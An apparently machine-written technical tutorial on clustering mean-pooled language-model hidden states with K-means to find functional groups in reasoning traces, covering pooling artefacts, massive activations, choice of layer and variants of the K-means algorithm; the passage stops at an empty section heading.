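# Clustering mean-pooled sequence embeddings with K-means: finding functional groups in a model's representations and testing whether they are real

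## What is clustered, and what a functional group would be

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. While it runs, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece, and researchers can copy these lists to study what happens inside the model. They commonly average the lists over a stretch of text, such as a sentence, and sort the averages into groups with a clustering algorithm, often K-means. They then read the passages in each group and name the group, for instance "calculation" or "checking". Since 2025 this has become a regular way to study models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

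If a group named "checking" really collects the moments when a model checks its work, an observer could count those moments, see whether they are missing before a mistake, or try to bring them about. The name would not justify any of these uses if the group only collected sentences with similar wording.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words or other basic symbols. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a single token is processed by the kind of network behind most current language models. The model first turns the token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that initially reflects only the token and its position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. One component of each layer, attention, brings in information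 from earlier tokens, so "bank" in a passage about mud and fish gets a different vector from "bank" in a passage about loans. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and 2,880 numbers per hidden state, while the largest Llama model the paper lists has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. A 4,000-token text therefore produces 96,000 hidden states in gpt-oss-20b, or about 276 million numbers.

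A vector of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. During training, a model comes to use certain directions in that space for properties that help it predict text. Inputs that share many of these properties land near one another, which is why different cats occupy one region in Beckmann and Queloz's example. Clustering is appealing because nearness might therefore reflect what the model treats as alike. But nearness might also reflect other things, such as the context in which a sentence appears. Attention uses the whole preceding text, so a sentence's hidden states depend partly on everything before it, and a model that writes the same sentence twice will generally have different vectors for the two occurrences.

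### The procedure on six sentences

Suppose a model has to count the bottles in 12 crates of 8, plus 10 loose ones, and writes the six sentences below. The vectors are invented and have two numbers each to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Sentence | Average vector | Cluster (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the number of bottles. | (2, 1) | A |
| 2 | The question asks for bottles, not crates. | (3, 2) | A |
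| 3 | 12 × 8 = 96. | (8, 2) | B |
| 4 | 96 + 10 = 106. | (9, 1) | B |
| 5 | Wait, check that. | (2, 7) | C |
| 6 | 10 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 96. | (7, 3) | B |

The researcher first cuts the text into sequences, the stretches of tokens that each count as one item. Here, each sequence is a sentence. The researcher then chooses a layer and reads out the hidden state of every token at that layer. Sentence 5 has five tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and their hidden states might be (1, 9), (3, 7), (2, 9), (3, 6) and (1, 4). Mean-pooling averages these number by number to give the sequence vector, (2, 7).

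K-means then takes the six sequence vectors and a number K that the researcher has picked. It searches for K centroids, the averages of the clusters, that minimize the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centroid. For K = 3, the centroids lie at (2.5, 1.5), (8, 2) and (2, 7). The researcher reads the sentences in each cluster and names the clusters "restating the problem", "calculating" and "doubting".

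Sentence 6 falls in a cluster that doesn't match its function. It checks the first multiplication by repeating it another way, but it looks like a calculation, and K-means groups it with the calculations. With K = 2, sentence 5 joins the two restatements, and the clusters simply separate words from equations. The algorithm made no mistake in either case, because it used only the positions of the six points, and those didn't capture the purpose of sentence 6.

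Real studies follow the same steps with more of everything. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, applied them to a 64-layer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut its reasoning traces, the text it writes on the way to an answer, at every line break. For a step with L tokens and hidden states h₁ to h_L at one layer, by default layer 58, the sequence vector is

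s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

and K-means with K = 200 assigns each s to the nearest of 200 centroids. (They went on to link the clusters in the order in which the model visited them, which turns each trace into a "reasoning graph".) Among the clusters from a set of school mathematics problems, one that they labelled "Multiplicative" contains "First leg: 10 × 30 = 300", one labelled "Additive" contains "Total sofas: 20 + 64 = 84", and one labelled "Wait" holds steps that begin with that word. The names fit. But the members of each cluster also share a multiplication sign, a plus sign or an opening word, so these examples cannot separate a common function from common wording.

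In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b steer a figure through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They averaged the model's hidden states over each reasoning sentence and clustered the averages without using labels. Only afterward did they use labels for what the sentences mean, to help interpret the clusters.

### Why whole sentences

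Both studies could have clustered single tokens, but the roles of interest seldom fit into one token. An equals sign, for example, can appear in a calculation and in its later verification, and the sign alone doesn't show which one it belongs to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They used another language model, rather than clustering, to sort a reasoning model's sentences into eight functions, including problem setup, active computation and self checking. On hard mathematics problems, the average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. An analyst can read 144 sentences, but would find it much harder to read 4,208 separate tokens and work out how they belong together.

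In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) mean-pooled the model's own hidden states by sentence, as Okcu and colleagues later did, on the stated assumption that one to three kinds of reasoning mainly characterise each sentence. They grouped the results with a small sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. A sentence can therefore belong to several categories at once, whereas K-means assigns it to exactly one.

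Studies differ in how they divide a trace into steps. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) prompted the model to begin every step with a numbered header, which makes the steps easy to separate but also changes what the model writes. It then ran K-means with K = 7 on vectors that summarise how the last-layer hidden states vary over a step and all the steps before it, rather than on averages of those states. Each vector therefore depends, by construction, on the step's position in the trace.

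The choice of which model supplies the vectors matters more. *SARL* (2026), which rewards a model in training for the structure of its reasoning, takes its step vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which turns passages into vectors. The resulting clusters group steps by how the embedding model represents their text. They may describe the text very well, but they are at best indirect evidence about what the reasoning model computes. The motive for clustering is still the same. A reasoning function such as calculation recurs at different points of a trace with different quantities, and clustering should group those recurrences together.

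### Where the method came from

Researchers clustered hidden states before the current models existed, using recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single hidden state from each symbol to the next. They suspected that a network trained on strings from a simple grammar had in effect learned a finite-state machine, which is a short list of states with rules for moving between them. To extract the machine, they recorded the hidden state after every symbol, grouped the recordings into a few discrete states and drew the transitions. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) review this work in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* and find that researchers used K-means, self-organising maps and hierarchical clustering, mostly on artificial languages of zeros and ones. In such tests the experimenter has written the grammar and can compare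 the extracted machine with it, whereas studies of reasoning traces have no known correct structure to compare their results with.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, applied the approach to ordinary text. They ran K-means on individual hidden states, without pooling. With K = 2, a favourable film review of nine words (after the removal of filler words) became the string 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, followed by the label "positive". From many such strings they built a machine with probabilistic transitions. On real-world data, it agreed with the network's classifications more than 90% of the time on average, compared with under 60% for an earlier method. The method depends on their stated assumption that nearby hidden states behave alike. Anyone who clusters sequence vectors makes the same assumption, and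 also assumes that it still holds after the hidden states are averaged.

The averaging has a different origin, partly in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Chains differ in length, so comparing whole proteins requires a vector of fixed size. Pinheiro-Junior, Alirahimi and colleagues (2024) compared toxins from a cave-dwelling crustacean with related proteins in *Diversely evolved xibalbin variants from remipede venom inhibit potassium channels*. They used the standard solution of averaging the vectors of all the amino acids, which gives 1,024 numbers for any protein. They then projected these vectors to three dimensions and coloured the points by groups already known, without running K-means. They could rely on earlier findings that distance between such vectors is related to protein function. "Function" there means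 what the protein does in an organism, such as blocking a potassium channel, which a laboratory can measure, rather than a role in the protein model's computation.

Work on reasoning brought the two lines of research together. Minegishi and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the idea of extracting a reasoning graph by running K-means on a language model's internal states. Minegishi's group applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Since then, studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied how they divide the reasoning trace into steps, which vector represents each step, and how many clusters they allow.

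### Three claims that a clustering might support

A researcher who reports clusters may be making a modest claim or a very strong one, and the papers do not always say which.

The modest claim is that the clusters are a useful summary. In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Hennig calls the aims of clustering "constructive" when the analyst wants to split up the data for a practical purpose, whether or not the parts differ in any essential way. Market segments can be useful to a company even if its customers form one continuous spread. Hennig's *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) adds that assigning every observation to its closest centroid, as K-means does, suits many aims of this kind. Supporting the modest claim requires evidence that a centroid represents its members without losing too much, or that the clusters track something of interest. Okcu and colleagues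 have evidence of the second kind. They located the point in each trace after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One of their clusters accounts for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, but only 5.9% of sentences from matching positions in the same traces. This difference is informative even if no gap surrounds the cluster.

A stronger claim is that the data contain separated groups, dense regions of vectors with emptier space between them. Hennig calls the search for real structure a "realist" aim and warns that data alone cannot settle what counts as real. The output of K-means cannot settle it either, because the algorithm returns K clusters from any set of at least K distinct points, even if they are perfectly evenly spread. Supporting the claim requires comparing the real vectors with a null model, which is artificial or altered data that resemble them but contain no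 groups, and finding the same groups again in new samples. Plots are a poor substitute for these tests. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) presents two-dimensional maps of reasoning steps, built from spectral summaries of each step instead of averages, and concludes from them that the steps "naturally fall into functionally distinct groups". But the maps are coloured by cluster assignment, and any method that gives neighbouring points the same colour will tend to produce tidy patches. The patches are therefore weak evidence of gaps between groups and no evidence of function.

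The third claim is that the model uses each group as a unit. A functional group is a cluster whose members play the same role in the model's computation. Venhoff and colleagues use the term "reasoning mechanism" for a similar idea: a single operation, such as verifying an intermediate result or backtracking, that serves as a building block of the whole. Philosophers have worked on what would count as evidence for such a role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two conditions from Harding (2023): a pattern of activity must carry information about some property, and the system must use that information in performing its task. Beckmann and Queloz also require a causal role, which they illustrate with a 2024 experiment on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a direction that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they forced it to ten times its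 normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This kind of intervention, called steering, shows that the direction can drive behaviour, which correlation alone cannot show.

Separate clusters and functional differences need separate evidence, because either can occur without the other. Hennig points out that men and women may not form separate clusters in an attitude survey, although the distinction between them is real. Similarly, the embeddings of sequences that serve one function in a model might be scattered among those of other sequences. Conversely, sentences in two languages could easily form two clean clusters while serving the same function. This could arise in a case like the one Minegishi and colleagues observed, where a 14-billion-parameter model switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

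Even good prediction leaves the third claim open. From the hidden states of the last few reasoning tokens, Okcu and colleagues could estimate quite well how settled the model's choice of move was (a rank correlation of 0.77). Yet when they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. The two results are only partly comparable, because they predicted how settled the choice was but tried to control which move the model chose. They conclude that the information may still play a causal role that these particular edits missed.

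## Averaging a sequence's tokens into one vector

K-means receives only the sequence vectors, so if averaging removes a difference between two sentences, no later step can restore it. Averaging can also exaggerate differences, which may then affect the clusters. For a sequence of n tokens, the mean-pooled vector s = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the n hidden states. Like the centroid of a cluster, it summarizes a set of vectors by their mean and can represent them poorly.

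### What the average keeps and loses

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) examines the averaging step in three text-embedding models. It rewrites each token's vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, some of which match grammatical properties such as being an adjective or a numeral. Averaging the tokens also averages the weights, so each property enters the sequence vector at its mean strength. Properties that most tokens share are preserved, but a property with strength 1 on each of ten tokens contributes the same amount to the average as one with strength 10 on a single token.

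A single decisive word usually has little direct effect on a sentence's average. In the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, a sentence has about 29 tokens, so a change to one token's hidden state moves the average by only 1/29 as much. Attention can partly make up for this by carrying information about the word to later tokens, but it can't carry it to earlier ones. A doubt at the start of a sentence, such as "Wait", should therefore affect the average more than the same doubt at the end, such as "which is wrong".

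The average also ignores the order of the vectors, so it keeps only the information about word order that the model has already encoded in individual token vectors. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of two passages with the same function words in different orders, which mean-pooling would make indistinguishable. This is slightly too strong for hidden states, because rearranging the words changes the vectors.

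When a sentence has two functions, its mean vector can fall between their clusters. In the bottle example, the centroids were at (8, 2) for calculations, (2, 7) for doubts and (2.5, 1.5) for restatements of the problem. A sentence that was half calculation and half doubt would have the vector (5, 4.5), which is equally far from all three centroids. A small change in that vector could put the sentence in the restatement cluster, even though it contains no restatement.

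Finally, two sequences can have the same average even though the tokens of one are much more spread out. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this in text encoders with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread tokens. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older general-purpose encoder. It averaged only 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to pull related texts together and push unrelated ones apart. Seven of the eight encoders with such training scored lower than the models they started from, probably because the training acts directly on the average and encourages tokens to bunch around it. Language models that write reasoning traces are trained to predict tokens, which doesn't act directly on their averages, so the low scores may not carry over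 to them.

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tested pooling inside language models by replacing the hidden states of each word's tokens with one pooled vector partway through the layers, then letting the model continue. The model had to name a term from its definition, and the test included only definitions it had already solved. In Llama3-8B, averaging a quarter of the way through the layers lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging near the first layer lowered it by 25. These averages covered only the tokens within single words. Averaging over whole phrases caused sharp drops when the models had to find synonyms or more general terms. A sentence's average may describe the sentence well, but the model evidently uses details that the average lacks.

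### Where one sequence ends and the next begins

The rule for cutting the text decides which tokens get mixed. Suppose the model had written "Wait, check that." and "10 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 96." on one line, and the researcher had cut at line breaks, as Minegishi and colleagues did. The first sentence has five tokens with the average (2, 7), and the second has ten with the average (7, 3). The combined step would have the vector

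(5 × (2, 7) + 10 × (7, 3)) / 15 ≈ (5.3, 4.3)

and K-means with K = 3 would give it a cluster of its own, which a reader would probably name "checking". With cuts at full stops, the same words produced a "doubting" cluster and hid the check among the calculations. The model's computation is identical in both cases.

Longer pieces usually mix more content. To separate the effects of length and mixture, *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) builds longer texts by repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining neighbouring sentences or joining random ones. It argues that pooling over changes of meaning, more than length itself, makes the embeddings of long texts crowd together. For reasoning traces, this favours cutting where the function changes over cutting at a fixed number of tokens. But the researcher doesn't know where the function changes before finding the functions, and punctuation marks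 those changes only roughly.

### Why short sequences scatter

Even if the cuts are perfect, a short sequence has a noisier average than a long one. Let c be the centre for sequences of one kind, and write each hidden state as c plus a deviation. Let V be the total variance, meaning the expected squared length of a deviation. The sequence vector then differs from c by the average of n deviations. The squared length of that average is a sum of n² products, divided by n². The n products of a deviation with itself contribute V each. If the tokens vary independently, the remaining products contribute nothing on average, and the expected squared distance from the centre is

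nV / n² = V / n

With V = 400, that is 80 for a sequence of 5 tokens and 10 for one of 40.

Tokens in a sentence are not independent, since they share a topic and a context. If every pair of deviations has correlation r, each of the n(n − 1) mixed products contributes rV, and the expected squared distance becomes

V(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For r = 0.1, this gives 112 for 5 tokens and 49 for 40 tokens. Correlation increases the scatter of both short and long sequences, but it narrows the gap between them. The value never falls below rV, which is 40 here, however long the sequence is.

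K-means tries to reduce the total squared distance to the centroids. If a dataset has equally many sequences of 5 and of 40 tokens, all with the same centre and the same function, the short ones supply 70% of that total when r = 0.1 and 89% when tokens are independent. Extra centroids therefore reduce the total most when placed among the short sequences. K-means can then produce one compact cluster of long sequences surrounded by several clusters of short ones, and an analyst who reads the short ones will probably find some wording to name those clusters by.

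In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, embedded them with separate text encoders and computed the average cosine similarity between comments. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With mean-pooled DeBERTa, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. For vectors scaled to length 1, the average squared distance therefore fell from 0.192 to 0.064. This is a threefold drop for comments 15 times longer, much smaller than V/n would predict, as would be expected if tokens are correlated and the comments also differ in content.

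The encoders differed a great deal, even those trained for sentence similarity. Similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. Length can also move the centre. After subtracting the overall average from the DeBERTa vectors and rescaling them, Liu and Shu found the very short and very long comments in separate regions, which K-means could easily return as clusters.

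### Coordinates and directions that outweigh the rest

K-means adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so one enormous coordinate can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Current language models have such coordinates, called massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed them in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the values reach about 400.

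*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these huge values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add them, later layers carry them forward, and layers near the end cancel them. They affect a few coordinates on a few tokens, almost exclusively the first token of the input and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Researchers also split reasoning traces at these delimiters. If the full stop of a 5-token sentence has a coordinate of 400, it adds 80 to that coordinate of the average and 6,400 to the average's squared length, compared with a total expected scatter of 80 for such a sentence in the example above. In a 40-token sentence, the same full stop adds only 100 to the squared length. If only some full stops have the spike, K-means may group sentences by whether they contain a spike.

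The first token is worth treating separately because its whole hidden state is unusual. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first token's vector typically grew to 1,000 to 10,000 times its earlier length. They proved that one such vector makes a single direction dominate a text's hidden states. Sun and colleagues report that after the spike appears, these vectors point in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

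Together, these findings imply a second length effect. Suppose ordinary hidden states have norm 1 and the first token's has norm 1,000. The first token then contributes a vector of norm 20 to the average of a 50-token text and norm 10 to that of a 100-token text. The two averages therefore differ by about 10 because of text length alone, while the ordinary tokens can add a difference of at most 2. K-means would sort such texts mainly by length. A sentence from the middle of a reasoning trace avoids this problem if the researcher reads its hidden states while the model processes the whole trace. If the researcher feeds each sentence or document to the model separately, every sequence contains a first token.

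Hidden states also tend to share a large common component. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture and tracked its mean token vector. Late in training, almost all token vectors in the deepest layer pointed partly in the direction of the mean, which nearly coincided with the strongest single direction in the data (a cosine close to 0.99). In deep layers, this shared component came to account for about 95% of the squared size of a typical extreme value. The degree of lopsidedness varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most lopsided of six models, although it measured token vectors before the first layer.

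A shared component affects K-means only if its amount varies between sequences, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged. In Liu and Shu's data, longer comments lay closer to the shared direction. The correlation between closeness and the logarithm of length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

### Preparing the vectors

The simplest remedy is to leave troublesome tokens out of the average. The researcher should drop the first token whatever it is, not only when it is the special marker that many models place at the start of a text. When Mao and colleagues omitted the marker and used random tokens, the Czech word "stejně" developed massive activations in one example because it came first. Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary behaves this way in the first position. The researcher should also check the lengths of the remaining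 token vectors for outliers. Dropping every full stop as well would be riskier, because a full stop has the entire sentence before it and may hold a useful summary.

Another option is to scale each token's hidden state to a common length before averaging. Every token then has equal weight, so the first token in a sequence of n tokens can supply no more than 1/n of the total. Each layer in Llama and Qwen similarly rescales the hidden states before using them. Scaling discards any information in the lengths of the vectors.

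Centring, which subtracts the average of all the sequence vectors from each one, does not affect K-means on its own, for the reason given above. It changes the result only if the researcher then scales each vector to unit length. A vector near the overall average becomes very short after centring, so rescaling it amplifies the remaining noise. In Liu and Shu's truncation test, the average similarity after both steps was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so the two steps had replaced one length effect with another. Liu and Shu also applied them to a 2024 experiment in which stories written with AI help resembled one another more, and found that they could reverse the effect.

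Scaling the averages to unit length without centring removes differences in their length. Some of those differences are artefacts, because averages of short sequences are noisier, which makes them longer on the whole. With V = 400 and a centre at a squared distance of 100 from the origin, the expected squared length is 180 for averages of 5 independent tokens and 110 for averages of 40. Rescaling doesn't remove the noise in the averages' direction. Noise still makes up 44% of the squared length for the 5-token sequences and 9% for the 40-token ones.

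To stop a few coordinates from dominating, a researcher can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) did this with averages of Mistral-7B's activations over paragraphs, but used them to train classifiers of text type rather than to run K-means. This scaling makes a coordinate containing only noise count as much as an informative one, and K-means, unlike a classifier, cannot learn to ignore it.

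Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and researchers usually keep the first few dozen. This discards much scattered noise, but the directions of greatest variance may reflect length or a massive activation. In the DeBERTa vectors, the first component accounted for 32% of the variance and the first ten for 66%. The opposite approach is to subtract the mean and delete the top components, on the grounds that they mostly reflect word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* traces this approach to Mu and Viswanath (2018). *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) warns that the dominant directions may partly encode syntax, so deleting them could remove real structure.

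No way of preparing the vectors is neutral, and the choice should depend on what the researcher finds in the particular model. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 when they added another rescaling step to each layer, and to 92 in another variant. A preparation that improves the clusters in one model could be useless or harmful in another. If the clusters change substantially when the preparation changes slightly, they are weak evidence for groups in the model. The most direct control for length is to compare sequences only with others of similar length, as Liu and Shu did with five word-count bands.

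### Other ways to pool

The main alternative to the average is the hidden state of the last token, which is computed with the whole sequence as context. Maximum pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate over all tokens, so it keeps a signal that appears only once, but it also keeps outliers. Weighted averages give some tokens more influence, such as those that receive more attention.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each of 17 concepts, such as academic tone or hedging, a classifier had to separate passages with the concept from passages without it. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. The score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A hierarchical average scored best at 0.780, and the last token scored 0.764. Plain and attention-weighted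 averages were also in the top group, while a weighting that reduces the influence of common words did badly. The plain average's score varied by less than 0.009 between models, compared with 0.026 for the last token. These results may slightly overstate the advantage of averaging, because Agarwal used plain averages to choose the layer for each model.

Other comparisons point in different directions, mainly because the tasks differ.

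| Comparison | Average | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents with a Gemma 3 model (ranking score) | 35.9 | 49.3 |
| Classifying texts with a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, first dataset (F1) | 0.864 | 0.853 |
| The same, second dataset (F1) | 0.851 | 0.866 |
| Predicting the next token with Llama3-8B (top-10 accuracy, %) | 56.0 | 90.6 |

The document scores come from *M3DR* (2025), the classification scores from *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) and the prediction scores from *Pool Me Wisely* (2025). The prediction result is unsurprising, since models learn to put the information for the next token in the last position. But *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) finds that last-token embeddings deteriorate sharply as texts get longer, while averages deteriorate less.

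Maximum pooling has a mixed record. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it did worse than the last token in every case. But in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token was best for the environmental theme and maximum pooling was best for the other two. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed features over tokens. A sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the vector also reflects the sequence's length unless a later step removes that effect. They mostly converted each sum to a yes or no based on whether it exceeded a threshold.

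These comparisons are only a partial guide for clustering, because nearly all of them train a classifier or fine-tune the model, and a trained system can learn to ignore a massive activation. The last token of a reasoning step has a further problem. It is usually a full stop or a line break, and if it has a massive activation, its hidden state will be nearly the same as that of any other such token, with only relatively tiny differences between steps. When Aljaafari and colleagues replaced words with their last tokens a quarter of the way through Llama3-8B, accuracy fell by 95 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they used averages. On this evidence, the average is a sensible default for short steps, and the last token is useful as a second check.

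### Choosing the layer

Each layer gives a different set of sequence vectors, and studies disagree about which layer is best. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues evaluated a range of models on 32 embedding tasks, including clustering and classification. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, at 10 to 20% above the early and late layers. Gallifant and colleagues also found a slight advantage for middle layers in Gemma 2. But in Mistral-7B, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues identified a paragraph's type better from deeper layers. Agarwal's procedure chose the deepest of three candidate layers for Llama and the middle one for Gemma and Mistral.

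The middle layers are the most informative, but they also contain the massive activations, which distort K-means most there. Using a later layer doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The default layer of Minegishi and colleagues lies about 91% of the way through a model built on Qwen, and Sun and colleagues found that in the related Qwen2.5 14B, the massive activations begin to be cancelled only at about 94%. Late layers also increasingly work to predict the next token, so clusters there may partly reflect which word comes next rather than what the sentence does.

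If some sequences have trustworthy labels, the researcher can choose the layer that best separates the labeled groups and then cluster other sequences at that layer. Without labels, it is safer to fix the layer in advance and also report results from several others. Picking the layer with the tidiest clusters is a poor substitute, because a single dominant direction, such as one created by the first token, can make clusters look tidy, and clusters in data drawn from a null model with the same covariance may look just as tidy.

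## How K-means divides the vectors, with or without real groups

For sequence vectors s₁ to s_N and centroids c₁ to c_K, the total squared distance that K-means tries to minimize is

J = Σᵢ minₖ ‖sᵢ − cₖ‖²

A low J means that K points can represent the whole dataset without much error. J doesn't depend on whether empty space separates the clusters.

### Lloyd's algorithm

Finding the lowest possible J is NP-hard (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026, *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*), so no known method finds the best centroids quickly for every dataset. Most software uses Lloyd's algorithm, which isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest J. It starts with K provisional centroids, then alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. It stops when the assignments no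 longer change or the centroids barely move.

K-means takes only two rounds to cluster the six sentences about bottles when K = 3 and the starting centroids are the vectors of sentences 1, 2 and 3.

| Step | Centroids | Clusters (by sentence) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and assign | (2, 1), (3, 2), (8, 2) | 1 / 2, 5 / 3, 4, 6 | 30 |
| Update | (2, 1), (2.5, 4.5), (8, 2) | 1 / 2, 5 / 3, 4, 6 | 17 |
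| Assign | (2, 1), (2.5, 4.5), (8, 2) | 1, 2 / 5 / 3, 4, 6 | 12.5 |
| Update | (2.5, 1.5), (2, 7), (8, 2) | 1, 2 / 5 / 3, 4, 6 | 5 |

Another assignment step changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Neither step can increase J, because assigning a vector to its nearest centroid can't increase its distance, and the mean of a set is the point with the smallest total squared distance to that set. Since J never rises and there are only finitely many ways to divide N vectors among K clusters, the algorithm must eventually stop.

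But Lloyd's algorithm may stop at a poor division. If it starts from sentences 1, 3 and 4 instead, it ends with sentence 4 alone, sentences 3 and 6 together, and the doubt ("Wait, check that.") grouped with the two restatements of the problem. J is then 22.3 instead of 5. The algorithm stops there because no sentence is closer to another cluster's centroid than to its own.

### Better starting points

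Arthur and Vassilvitskii's *k-means++* spreads out the starting centroids. It picks the first at random from the data points, then picks each later one with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If sentence 4 is picked first, the squared distances from it to sentences 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are 49, 37, 2, 85 and 8. Sentence 5, the farthest, then has a 47% chance of being picked next, and sentence 3, the nearest, has a 1% chance. A uniform draw would give each of the five a 20% chance.

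This makes a large difference when the data contain separate groups. Arthur and Vassilvitskii generated 10,000 points in 25 tight, well-separated groups in 15 dimensions and ran K-means with K = 25. Over 20 runs from uniformly random starts, the squared distance averaged 48,050, and the best run ended at 25,735. With k-means++, the average was 15.8. Random starts tend to put two centroids in one group and none in another, and the centroids can't then cross the gap between groups.

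Researchers usually also repeat the procedure from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Repetition alone would not have fixed the random starts in that test, since all 20 attempts failed. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that with their method the expected J is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the minimum. For the 200 clusters that Minegishi and colleagues used, that bound is about 58 times the minimum, which is a weak guarantee, but results in practice are typically much better.

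### When the algorithm hardly moves

K-means can also fail because sequence vectors have thousands of coordinates. Each vector pulls its cluster's centroid toward itself, because the centroid is an average that includes it. Lederman and colleagues proved that with enough noise and enough dimensions, this pull keeps almost every vector in its starting cluster. Lloyd's algorithm then returns nearly the same division it started with, even when other methods could easily find the true groups.

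Their formulas show the effect in a small case, where two clusters of 10 points match the true groups except for one misplaced point. In each dimension, the noise has variance 10 and the groups' true centres have variance 1. The misplaced point's expected squared distance per dimension is 10.62 to the centroid of the wrong cluster it is in and 11 to the centroid of the right one. With many dimensions, chance fluctuations average out, so the point almost certainly stays in the wrong cluster.

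Hartigan's algorithm, an older variant that moves one point at a time, corrects for the pull. It multiplies the distance to a point's own centroid by m/(m − 1) and the distance to another centroid by m/(m + 1), where m is in each case the size of that centroid's cluster. In the example, the two distances become 11.8 and 10, and the point moves to the right cluster.

The theorem concerns extreme cases, in which the number of dimensions is on the order of the cube of the number of points, but a milder version of the problem appears in ordinary data. Lederman and colleagues clustered 200 newsgroup posts on two topics, with each post represented by 5,000 numbers, and kept the best of 500 starts for each algorithm. They scored the clusters by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the true topics and 1 if they match them. Lloyd's algorithm scored 0.27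 and Hartigan's scored 0.54, although their values of J differed by only about 0.1%. A clustering can therefore have a nearly optimal J and still recover the groups poorly.

This problem can affect a study with a few hundred sentences and thousands of coordinates. It can also affect a larger study with many small clusters, because each point shifts its centroid more when the cluster has fewer points. In simulations, reducing the vectors with principal component analysis before running Lloyd's algorithm helped substantially.

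### Mini-batches and the spherical variant

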